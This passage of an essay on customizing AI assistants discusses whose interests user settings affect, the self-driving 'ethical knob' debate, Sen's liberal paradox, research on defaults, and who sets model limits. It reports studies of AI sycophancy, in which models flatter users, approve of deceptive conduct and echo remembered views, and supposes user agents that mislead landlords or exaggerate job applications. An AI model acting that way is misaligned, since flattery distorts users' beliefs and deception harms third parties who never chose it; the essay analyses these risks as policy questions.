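The other experiments looked for a shared default and did not compare it with personalization. Collective Constitutional AI collected principles for a single model, and Collective Dialogues had people vote on a single set of guidelines for each topic.

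| Study | Participants | What was on offer | What people favored | Shared defaults among the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive.AI, first round | 102 people from the Global South | The current model, more user information, tracking preferences, or flags | Tracking preferences, in all four conditions | Only the current model |
| Inclusive.AI, second round | 75 blind people in the United States | The same four proposals | Flags in three conditions, tracking in one | Only the current model |
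| Generative Social Choice | 100 US residents, then 100 others | Written answers about personalization, then ratings of five statements | Privacy and user control, with truthfulness as a limit | The truthfulness rule, but no statement against personalization |
| Richter and colleagues | Users of AI image generators | Real proportions, equal proportions or active diversity | Real proportions | All three standards |
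| Political videos | 114 US internet users | Priorities for describing political videos | Factual clarity, objectivity and emotional neutrality | Standards for a good description, with no reported comparison to personalization |

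## Whether one user's settings affect other people

Customization is easiest to defend when a setting affects only the person who chooses it. For example, a user can turn on moral verdicts without affecting a neighbor who leaves them off. But some settings also affect people who had no say in them.

### Who bears the effects

| Setting | Who bears most of the effect | How it can reach other people |
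|---|---|---|
| Tone and emoji | The user | Hardly at all |
| Adult fiction | The user | The story may be about a real person, or a child may read it |
| Images of professions | Everyone who sees the images | Many similar images may change what people expect a nurse or a CEO to look like |
| Political persuasion | The user, then other citizens | The user votes, and may send the assistant's arguments to others |
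| An agent acting for the user | The people it deals with | It writes to them, bargains with them or makes decisions about them |

Whether a setting affects other people depends on how it is used, not only on the topic. Explicit fiction about invented adults mainly affects the person who reads it, but the same setting could produce a story about a colleague. A developer can let adults turn on explicit fiction and still block sexual stories about real people. A libertarian who asks for libertarian arguments mainly affects herself, but if she has the assistant write to 1,000 voters while posing as their neighbors, she affects people who never chose her settings.

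When a user reads an argument from an AI and then votes differently, her settings affect other people only through her own judgment. Newspapers and friends influence voters in the same way, and democracies do not usually restrict what citizens read because of how they might vote. The case for limiting settings is much stronger when a user's AI agent misleads a landlord during a rent negotiation, because this affects him directly and he cannot protect himself by changing his own settings.

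One leaflet with a female nurse and a male CEO makes no noticeable difference to anyone, but if millions of users choose the same kind of picture, children may grow up seeing little else. A developer that asked only whether each user's choice harmed somebody would allow all of these choices, even if their combined effect was bad. Philosophers have examined a similar conflict between individual choices and their combined result with self-driving cars.

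### The ethical knob

Suppose a self-driving car is about to crash and can only stay on course or swerve. In one scenario, staying on course kills several pedestrians and swerving kills one passer-by. In another, staying on course kills one pedestrian and swerving kills the passenger. In a third, staying on course kills several pedestrians and swerving kills the passenger. Somebody has to decide in advance what the car will do in each case.

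Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explore letting passengers decide whose lives a self-driving car should prioritize in a crash. Their imagined knob has three settings: altruistic, which favors people outside the car; egoistic, which favors its passengers; and impartial, which gives every life equal importance. The law often excuses a driver who kills someone else to save her own life, but it may not excuse a programmer who makes that choice for her. The knob would instead leave the choice to the passenger whose life is in danger.

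In the first scenario, where the passenger is safe either way, the knob has no effect and the car minimizes deaths. So even this proposal gives users no say in how a car chooses between strangers.

A more precise version lets the passenger assign her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the remainder. For each course of action, the car calculates:

expected harm = weight of the life at risk × chance of death

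Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, while staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. If the passenger gives her own life a weight of 0.6 and the pedestrian's a weight of 0.4, the expected harm is 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for staying on course. The car swerves, even though she values her own life one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's.

More disturbingly, if the knob gives the passenger's life a weight of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk of death. The weighted expected harm is 0.05 for the pedestrian's death and 0.095 for the passenger's risk. Contissa and his coauthors doubt that this would be legal and want each legal system to decide how selfish a setting may be. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. The knob, like the customization that OpenAI proposed in 2023,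 needs limits that the user cannot change.

### Why everyone might prefer a mandatory setting

Gogoll and Müller, in *Autonomous cars*, argue that all cars should have the same setting, even though people disagree about what it should be. In their example, one car carries two people and the other carries one, and each of the three is equally likely to be the person alone. Suppose the occupants of only one car can survive. If both cars minimize deaths, the person who is alone always dies and the other two survive.

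If the cars instead protect their own passengers, the result depends on which car is able to act. Assume each car is equally likely to be the one that can. Half the time the car with one person sacrifices the two people in the other car, and half the time the car with two people sacrifices the one, for an average of 1.5 deaths. Each person's risk of dying is 1/2, compared with 1/3 when both cars minimize deaths.

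Everyone is safer if all the cars minimize deaths. But consider Johanna, the driver in Gogoll and Müller's example, and suppose her setting applies to whichever car she is in. Extending the example to cases where she chooses differently from everyone else gives her these chances of dying:

| Johanna's setting | Others minimize deaths | Others protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
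| Protect her own car's passengers | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever the others choose. If they choose to minimize deaths, the selfish setting lowers her risk from 1/3 to 1/6, because her own car will never sacrifice her. If they choose the selfish setting, it lowers her risk from 2/3 to 1/2. Everyone else has the same reason to be selfish, so they all end up with a risk of 1/2, when it would have been 1/3 if they had all chosen to minimize deaths. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

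Gogoll and Müller conclude that governments should require every car to follow one rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They argue that people would accept this rule for their own safety, even if they weren't altruistic, as long as everyone else had to follow it too.

### Objections to the mandatory setting

The dilemma arises only if most people would choose the selfish setting. Contissa and his coauthors cite 2015 surveys in which most participants wanted other people's cars to minimize deaths but their own car to protect its passengers. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) found less selfish preferences when they surveyed 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. Only 23.4% of the British participants and 15.6% of the Japanese wanted to buy a car that always saved its occupants. In Britain,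 the most popular choice was a car that saved the most lives (45.7%), while in Japan it was a car that saved pedestrians (56.9%).

But these answers were easy to change. When the researchers asked people to imagine a young family member often riding in the car, 57% in Britain and 40.2% in Japan chose to save the occupants. Parents buying a real car might well think of their children first.

A mandatory setting could also discourage people from buying driverless cars. Before they learned about the possible settings, 74% of the British participants and 82% of the Japanese said they were likely to buy one. The British figure would fall to 47% if every car had to save its occupants, and the Japanese figure would fall to 60% if every car had to save pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting people choose would lead to the most sales and might therefore save the most lives.

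Letting people choose their driverless car's settings could reduce total deaths, even if they choose selfishly, by persuading more people to switch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year and that driverless cars would cut this by 90% if everyone switched. If half of drivers switch under a mandatory setting, 550 people still die each year. If personal settings persuade three-quarters to switch, 325 die. Even if selfish settings made driverless cars one and a half times as deadly, about 363 would die, which is still fewer than under the mandatory setting.

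The survey is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. The first question did not mention that a car might have to choose who dies, so learning this alone may have discouraged some people from buying one. The researchers also asked which setting people would pick if they bought a car, but not how likely they were to buy one if other drivers could choose selfish settings. Johanna might avoid driverless cars because other drivers could do that.

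In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings because either way a car sacrifices people who never agreed to it. He compares the mandatory setting to John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer randomly picks healthy people to be killed so that their organs can save others. The lottery might reduce deaths, but people would live in fear of it. Bracanović would give cars no rules for choosing one life over another. A car without such rules still hits somebody, but nobody has planned whom to sacrifice. Similarly, an AI model still does something when its developer removes a rule.

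Germany's experience suggests that the law may not settle the matter quickly. A government ethics commission reported that human lives must not be "offset" against each other, and Germany took the lead in regulating self-driving cars with a 2021 act. But *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

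When a self-driving car faces a crash dilemma, saving the passenger kills someone else. A user who turns on moral verdicts in her AI assistant doesn't gain by harming her neighbor, so she gets no advantage from being the only person to do it. If people care only about their own assistants, requiring everyone to use the same setting would make some of them worse off without making anyone better off.

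A user also has time to think about an AI's verdict. She can ignore it, ask a friend or change the setting later, but nobody can undo a self-driving car's choice after a crash.

The comparison works better for agents that compete with one another. *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles* (Sell, 2023) assigns points to the outcomes of the dilemma between two drivers. Each gets 8 if both choose the impartial setting and 4 if both choose the selfish one. If only one is selfish, that driver gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The same numbers could describe two job applicants whose agents write their applications. An applicant whose agent exaggerates has an advantage over one whose agent is honest. If both agents exaggerate, the employer stops believing either, and the applicants lose a way to show what they can do.

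Here a rule against deception would benefit the applicants and the employer. It would work only if it covered most agents, since an honest agent would otherwise put its user at a disadvantage. For cars, Sell mentions higher insurance prices or taxes as ways to make selfish settings less attractive. Similarly, an employer could reject applications that contain false claims, if it could detect them.

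If a developer's limits on a chatbot are too strict, some users will switch to a model with fewer limits, perhaps one that runs on their own computer. A limit meant to protect other people may then protect fewer of them than a looser one would. This supports having few limits more than it supports having none.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Some people may care about other people's settings in themselves, not only about the consequences. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that such preferences can bring individual freedom into conflict with the seemingly harmless principle that society should not choose one outcome if everyone prefers another. "Paretian" refers to this principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

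Suppose Petra dislikes moral verdicts from AI, and her brother Luis likes them. Petra wants her own assistant to withhold verdicts, but she cares even more about Luis's, because she thinks he is too easily led. Luis wants verdicts from his own assistant, but he cares even more that Petra should get them, because he thinks she never hears a view that challenges hers. Give each of them 1 point for having the setting they want on their own assistant and 2 points if the other's assistant has the setting they want it to have:

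| Petra's assistant | Luis's assistant | Points for Petra | Points for Luis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds verdicts | Withholds verdicts | 3 | 0 |
| Gives verdicts | Withholds verdicts | 2 | 2 |
| Withholds verdicts | Gives verdicts | 1 | 1 |
| Gives verdicts | Gives verdicts | 0 | 3 |

If both assistants withhold verdicts, Luis can gain a point by turning verdicts on in his. If only Petra's assistant gives verdicts, she can gain a point by turning them off. Respect for their freedom means letting them make these changes. Each of them is better off by 1 point with their own preferred setting, whatever the other does, so they end up in the third row, where Petra's assistant withholds verdicts and Luis's gives them.

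Luis and Petra would both prefer the second row, where each has the setting the other wanted for them, to the third. Suppose a planner tried to rank the outcomes while respecting everyone's freedom and unanimous preferences. Respecting Luis's freedom means ranking the third row above the first, and respecting Petra's means ranking the first above the second. But respecting their shared preference means ranking the second above the third, so the ranking is circular.

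In Sen's own example, as Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) explains it, a planner must give a risqué book to Prude, to Lewd or to nobody. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go to waste. If each man decides whether he himself reads the book, it goes to Lewd, although both would prefer that Prude read it.

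This result shows that no rule can protect even a little personal freedom, follow every unanimous preference and work for all possible combinations of preferences. It does not show that freedom is usually harmful. But a developer that promises to let users choose and to give people whatever they all prefer cannot always do both.

### Whether preferences about other people should count

The natural reply is that the developer should ignore Petra's opinion of Luis's settings. If the developer counts only what people want for their own assistants, the third row gives both of them what they want and the paradox disappears. Sen himself thinks, for example, that society should let each person choose whether to sleep on his back or his belly, even if most of the neighbors want a say.

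This reply gives up the requirement that a rule work for every possible combination of preferences. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, Christian List describes restrictions on people's preferences as one of the standard ways out of the paradox, and argues that a similar paradox arises for Philip Pettit's account of freedom. Economists have disputed Sen's result for decades. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, Erasmo traces one debate that began in 1971 and another in 1996, in which James Buchanan and Dennis Mueller took part.

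Petra and Luis could also make a deal in which she would turn verdicts on, he would turn them off, and each would gain a point. But if neither can see the other's assistant, each can gain another point by secretly switching back. Some people would find it odd to give up control of their own assistant for the satisfaction of controlling someone else's.

A developer can reasonably ignore preferences about other people's assistants when they are merely nosy, but some people have them because they expect to be affected themselves. Suppose that of the 440 opponents of rule R, 300 care only about their own assistants, 40 think moral advice from a machine is bad for anyone who takes it, and 100 fear that such advice will sway an election and change the laws they live under. The developer could disregard the 40 as trying to run other people's lives. To answer the 100, who are worried about their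 own lives, the developer would need evidence on whether an assistant's answers change what people believe and how they behave.

### Memory and flattery

Personalization could affect beliefs by making models more sycophantic, which means agreeing with users or praising them more than is warranted. An assistant that remembers a user's opinions can agree with them even when the user hasn't restated them.

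Jain, Park and colleagues tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They collected two weeks of real conversations with an AI from 38 people, then compared models' answers with and without this material. Models tended to be more agreeable with it. A condensed profile of the user, like those that memory features store, had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some models also became more agreeable after reading invented conversations unrelated to the user, with an increase of 15% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Part of the effect may therefore come from long conversations in general, not from what the model knows about a person.

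The researchers also checked whether models adopted the user's point of view. This increased only when a model could correctly infer that view. Better memory could therefore make the problem worse by helping a model understand its user and echo her more accurately. The study included only 38 people, so it is weak evidence of how common the effect is among users in general.

A shared default can also be sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering to users in general. The company later reported that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Removing personalization would not have prevented this failure. Users would also have found the flattery harder to avoid than a bad setting they had chosen themselves.

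### Effects on certainty and behavior

Flattery from a chatbot affects other people if it changes how users treat them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, one of which had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

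The other person in the quarrel bears part of that harm without having chosen anything. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized, so the effect on behavior may be smaller. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A user free to choose may therefore pick the assistant that makes her harder to live with, and a developer that learns from her ratings may encourage that choice.

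Political opinions can change in a similar way. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about divisive political topics. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots seemed to change people's views mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed the conversations mostly because the chatbot validated them. If so, developers might be able to make an assistant warm without making it one-sided. But participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as biased, so users may not notice when an assistant has become one-sided.

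Both sets of experiments compared more and less flattering chatbots, not personalized and shared ones. Together with the study of memory, they suggest that memory can make people more certain by making some models more agreeable. But none of the experiments tested both steps on the same people, and people who use an assistant for months may learn to discount its praise.

The Global Dialogues provide some evidence from everyday use. In them, 47% of participants said that chatbots make them more certain of their beliefs. The Collective Intelligence Project also reports that 13.7% knew someone whose interactions with AI had been deeply concerning or reality-distorting.

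The 47% figure does not measure harm, because someone who checks a correct belief and becomes more certain of it has benefited. People may also misjudge how a chatbot has affected them. Newspapers and friends make people more certain too, and the figure does not show whether chatbots do so more. It also does not separate people who use memory or personal settings from people who do not.

### Echo chambers and shared facts

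The wider fear is that everyone will end up in an echo chamber, hearing mainly opinions like their own. If assistants gave different users different facts, citizens would also find it harder to argue with each other. Two people who disagree about whether to raise a tax can have a useful debate, but not if they have different figures for how much the tax brings in.

A study that the Collective Intelligence Project worked on with the UK's AI Security Institute found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet oneself. This is a fair comparison because many people would otherwise use a search engine, where they choose the questions and the links to open. But a finding about what people learn about politics does not rule out effects on how strongly they hold their opinions.

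Personalization can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's particular reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. However, the researchers had instructed the model to change people's minds, and few users would choose that setting for themselves.

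These results fit the experiments on flattery. The danger seems to come less from the information a model has about the user than from how the developer has the model use it. A model can use a person's profession to choose a better example, or her earlier questions to skip what she already knows, but the same profile becomes harmful when the model uses it to select which facts to leave out.

A developer could therefore let users customize how the assistant explains things while keeping the facts the same for everyone, as the truthfulness rule in Generative Social Choice would require. To test this, the developer could ask the assistant the same factual question under many user profiles and compare the answers. The assistant would fail the test if a conservative and a liberal got different figures, or if only one of them heard about a serious objection.

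People with opposed politics may agree on such a standard. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to discuss political bias in AI. It reports more than 70% agreement across these groups on what counts as bias. People might still disagree about particular answers, but the result suggests that a limit on slanted facts would be easier to justify to everyone than a limit on verdicts.

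Verdicts have to be handled somewhat differently. If an assistant gives everyone the same opinion on euthanasia, it may push millions of voters in one direction. If it adapts its opinion to each user, the effects may partly cancel out in an election, but people on both sides may become more certain that they are right. If users can turn verdicts on but can't choose which verdict they get, the assistant avoids flattering them, but whoever trains the model has more influence. The 100 opponents who worry about elections could reasonably object to either arrangement, though how much weight their objection deserves would depend on the size of the effect.

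## Who sets the defaults and the limits

If users can set an assistant's behavior for themselves, it may seem that the public no longer has to agree on anything. But customization may only move the collective decision somewhere else:

1. Most people keep the default.
2. Every menu of settings has edges, so users cannot choose some behaviors at all.
3. Someone chooses the default and the edges of the menu.
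4. Therefore a shared decision remains.

To refute this argument, a defender of customization would have to answer both the point about defaults and the point about limits. If everyone changed their settings, the default would hardly matter, but the developer would still decide what nobody may choose. Even with no limits on the settings, people who never changed them would still get behavior that someone else picked.

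Somebody still decides for many other people, but that does not mean that the public should make the decision. A shared default is also easier to accept when people who dislike it can opt out.

### How strongly defaults influence people

Researchers have studied defaults in decisions such as organ donation, vaccination and personal finance. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* describes a meta-analysis that pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option when nothing is preselected, a shift of 0.68 would raise that share to about three-quarters.

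The effects varied widely around the average. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that many of the pooled studies found no effect or a negative one, and that the positive effects ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 standard deviations. Nearly all the variation between studies (I² = 98%) reflected real differences rather than chance, and the subject of the decision and other features of the studies explained very little of it. The average therefore may not apply to chatbots.

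The average may also be too high. In *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, Collins quotes a criticism of a different meta-analysis, which pooled about 200 papers on nudges (changes in how a choice is presented). When small, noisy studies get published only if they find a significant effect, the published effects are bound to be large, and pooling them preserves the exaggeration.

The differences may be partly due to how long people have to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people had to choose quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A user who stops to think about moral verdicts may therefore choose what she wants, but most users probably never think about a setting they have not opened.

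To see what these effects could mean for rule R, suppose all 1,000 people in the invented population see a settings page with verdicts already turned on. Without a preselected setting, all 440 opponents would have turned verdicts off. The table assumes that people's inclinations follow a bell curve and that the default shifts everyone toward R by the same amount.

| Shift toward R, in standard deviations | Opponents who turn verdicts off | Opponents who keep R |
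|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 401 | 39 |
| 0.68 | 203 | 237 |
| 0.8 | 171 | 269 |

Even the largest of these effects would leave more than a third of the opponents with the rule they want, so the experiments only weakly support the claim that nearly everyone keeps the default. But participants usually have the choice in front of them, while a chatbot user has to know that a setting exists and go looking for it, so figures on what users actually do are more relevant.

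### How many chatbot users change anything

The most direct figure comes from recruitment for a study of customization, *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for people in the United States and Britain who had personalized an AI companion in a lasting way, for example with custom instructions or by creating their own character. Only about 20% of the 1,071 people who responded said yes, while the other 858 answered "no", "not sure" or "maybe".

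This is a rough estimate. The sample did not represent the public, because the researchers recruited people with experience of social AI through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They later judged that 16 of the 213 people who said yes had misunderstood what customization meant. Some people who had given ChatGPT standing instructions for work might also have said no because they did not think of it as a companion.

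People also seem to make little use of a choice between models. Willison (2025) quoted figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the use of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning by itself, the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Evidently, many people who rarely or never selected a reasoning model themselves used one when the system selected it for them. Some may have had other reasons for not selecting one before, such as not needing it or knowing that free use was limited.

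When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it gave a much lower figure, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), so most users could not have chosen it. Fortune (2026) estimated that even 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, some of whom felt strongly attached to the model.

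None of these figures measures how many people would change a setting for moral verdicts. People might be more willing to change one clearly labeled setting than to write instructions or compare models. Still, the figures all suggest that most people keep an assistant's defaults. One in ten is a reasonable guess for the share of dissatisfied users who would change the setting.

### Defaults in the invented population

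Suppose R is the default and one in ten dissatisfied users switches. Of the 440 opponents, 44 turn verdicts off and 396 still have a rule they reject. Under community defaults, where group A gets R and group B gets the opposite, 200 people start out dissatisfied and 180 remain so. The table compares these results with other defaults and switching rates.

| Default | Dissatisfied at first | If 1 in 10 switches | If 1 in 5 switches | If half switch |
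|---|---|---|---|---|
| R for everyone | 440 | 396 | 352 | 220 |
| The opposite for everyone | 560 | 504 | 448 | 280 |
| Each community's preferred rule | 200 | 180 | 160 | 100 |

When few people switch, the choice of default matters more than the freedom to change it. If each community has its own default and one in ten switch, fewer people are left dissatisfied than if everyone starts with R and half of its opponents switch. This comparison assumes that the developer knows each person's community, which it often won't.

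A defender of customization can reply that the people who switch are likely to be those who care most, and that the 396 who remain may find verdicts only mildly annoying. This is plausible for people who know about the setting and leave it alone, but someone who has never heard of it can care a great deal and still keep the default.

### Asking every user at the start

A developer could ask each new user whether she wants moral verdicts, with neither answer preselected. If everyone answered carefully, all 1,000 people would get the rule they want. But some would skip the question, and the assistant would need a default for them. If three in ten of the 440 opponents skipped it and got R, 132 would have the wrong rule. If the developer instead gave everyone R without asking and one in ten opponents switched, 396 would have the wrong rule, three times as many.

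An assistant has far more defaults than anyone would want to go through before using it. Answering ten questions at 15 seconds each would take a person two and a half minutes. Simo writes in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that more than 800 million people use ChatGPT, so asking all of them would take over 33 million hours in total. A developer would have to ask only about the defaults that divide people most and matter most to them.

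Evidence is mixed on whether too many options overwhelm users. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found that offering more options had almost no average effect on people's motivation to choose or their satisfaction. But the effect varied considerably, and the experiments tested the number of options in a choice, not the number of questions in a row. Simo, an OpenAI executive, says the company's research found that many people prefer simple, guided control to a large number of settings.

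The timing of the questions also matters, because people who have just signed up want to start using the assistant and may rush through, picking whatever comes first. They may also have no idea what a moral verdict from an AI would be like. The developer could instead have the assistant wait until someone first asks a moral question, then ask whether she wants its opinion. People who never raise moral questions would then not have to make the choice. But this would work badly for an opponent of R who fears that she will give in at a difficult moment, because that is when the assistant would offer its opinion.

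A developer that wanted to avoid favoring either side could assign the default at random. On average, 500 of the 1,000 people would start with the wrong rule, 60 more than if the developer made R the default. Asking people is better, but whoever writes the questions still decides which subjects to include and how to describe them.

### The edges of the menu

In November 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a choice of eight personalities, including the default, professional, friendly, quirky and cynical. Simo conceded that eight "don't cover the full range of human diversity". She also wrote that OpenAI debates how much users should be able to customize ChatGPT, because an assistant they could edit completely might only tell them what they want to hear. She compared this to editing her husband so that he always agreed with her. That reasoning is OpenAI's judgment about what is good for its users,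 though many people would accept it.

Users can write any instruction they like instead of choosing from a menu, but the model follows it only within the developer's limits and only as well as its training allows. Simo acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes ignored instructions, for example by using dashes after a user had told it not to, and said that GPT-5.1 would follow them more reliably. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) raises particular concern about cases where a provider overrides behavior that the user has specified. Skjuve and colleagues warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which customizing an assistant gives people an illusion of control over a system that a company controls.

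The limits on personalization can also change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it after subscribers protested, and removed it again in February 2026. The company said it had used their feedback to give newer models more warmth and more ways to customize them. According to Fortune, some users complained that they felt less rapport with the replacement, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. The protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, but users had no vote on its second removal.

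OpenAI keeps changing the options it offers. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the company gave all ChatGPT users a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and let paying users keep the old one for three months. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it would retire two more models because few people used them. Only paying users could select those models, and they had to go into the settings to find them. Low use is weak evidence that people do not want an option, because the developer can cause low use by making the option hard to find.

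### Limits set by the developer, the public or the law

Today developers set most of the limits themselves. At OpenAI, any employee may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a group from teams such as research, product, safety and legal approves the final version. OpenAI says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for the wide range of people who use its models.

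It makes sense to give a developer this role because its staff see how people misuse the product, can test a rule before adopting it, and can correct a mistake in days. But they also have to consider their employer's interests. One of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which could encourage caution about anything that might embarrass the company. Users who object to a limit can complain or leave, but they cannot vote out the people who wrote it.

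Public input can bring in people with different interests. OpenAI sought such input in an August 2025 study, though company reviewers could reject whatever participants proposed. Public input could have more force if a developer promised in advance to adopt the result, or to publish its reasons each time it refused. But binding the company to the votes of about 1,000 paid participants would let them decide for hundreds of millions of users who did not choose them as representatives. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

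A law applies whether or not the developer agrees with it. China, for example, requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values," which also shows the danger of letting a government set limits that protect itself. In a democracy, voters can at least replace legislators, and courts can often strike down a law that violates people's rights. But laws are slow to change, and a national law covers only one country.

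Of the three, only a law can bind every developer in a country. This matters to the 100 opponents of R who fear that verdicts will sway an election. If one company turned verdicts off, its users could move to another assistant. A law could forbid all assistants from recommending a side in a referendum during the campaign, but allow verdicts on other questions and at other times. Legislators would still have to decide whether an answer that praises one side's main argument counts as a recommendation.

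These methods can also work together. In its 2023 call for proposals, OpenAI placed the experiments "within the bounds defined by the law" and said they were meant to complement government regulation, not replace it. Under this plan, legislators would set the outer limits, and the public would help decide what models do within them.

### Farrell's criticism

The political scientist Henry Farrell thought OpenAI's plan gave the public very little. In *There's a model for democratizing AI*, a 2023 issue of his newsletter *Programmable Mutter*, he summed up the company's call as "could we please have democracy, only without the politics?" He objected that the results would not bind OpenAI, so the exercise would provide only a "thin patina of legitimacy". He also thought the call treated democracy as individual citizens talking their way to consensus, and limited the public to awkward political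 questions that OpenAI preferred not to answer itself and that did not interfere with its profits.

Farrell's alternative starts from the idea that people often don't know what they want from a policy because they have had no chance to learn how it would affect them. Parties, unions and activist groups help them work this out and then fight for it. On this view, democracy needs countervailing power, meaning organizations strong enough to resist whoever would otherwise dominate. It can work without consensus as long as the losers accept that they have lost for now and can try again.

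Farrell's example is the 2023 strike by SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. Film studios had expected to get permanent rights to AI versions of actors, including actors who had died. After a strike lasting months, the studios agreed to let actors share in the profits from the technology. Farrell expected this victory to do more to democratize AI than any number of OpenAI's grants. The union had won limits that the studios did not want, which no participant in a public-input experiment could have done.

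He complains, correctly, that the results would not bind the company. OpenAI wrote that the experiments were not intended to be binding, "at least for now". Its later changes to the Model Spec show that public input can still have some effect.

The other two complaints need some qualification. OpenAI did emphasize deliberation, but it also listed majority voting and elected representatives among the possible ways to decide. Its sample questions went beyond delicate political subjects to include whether assistants should give medical, financial or legal advice and which categories of content developers should restrict, both of which could affect the company's business. Farrell's point about money is stronger. OpenAI said a democratic process could suitably address economic impact and the distribution of AI's benefits, but it left them out of the grants. Its stated reason was that researchers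 can test a change in a model's behavior by comparing versions of the model.

Unions are also an imperfect model for deciding how an assistant should behave. Actors share an employer and a livelihood, and they can stop work together. The 440 opponents of R share little besides their opinion about verdicts, and canceling their accounts would barely affect a company. Existing groups, such as churches, patients' associations or teachers' unions, might bargain for them more effectively, though each would speak for only some of its members.

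### The developers' reply

One reason OpenAI gives for keeping control of the most important limits is that participants in its 2025 study did not have to weigh one principle against another. Someone might approve of an erotic story, for example, without considering children's safety or the chance that some users would become emotionally reliant on the assistant. The study also did not ask people to weigh the risk of mass political persuasion. OpenAI therefore wants more deliberation and expert input before it makes more consequential changes, and it is especially cautious about rules with high authority.

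The reply is a good reason not to rewrite safety rules based on that study, but a weaker reason to keep the public away from those rules permanently, because OpenAI designed the study and could design another. A developer could inform participants first, as the Collective Dialogues project did. For example, the developer could show them the evidence on emotional reliance before asking whether adults should be able to choose an AI companion. Experts have to decide exactly which chemical details would help someone build a weapon, because participants can't judge that without seeing the details. But the public could still discuss how much useful chemistry an assistant should withhold for safety.

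Mass persuasion is also a risk with rule R. But OpenAI already lets users ask for verdicts, so it evidently considers that risk tolerable when people choose to receive them. The assistant's default for people who have not chosen is still an open question, and participants could weigh the risk of persuasion when they answer it.
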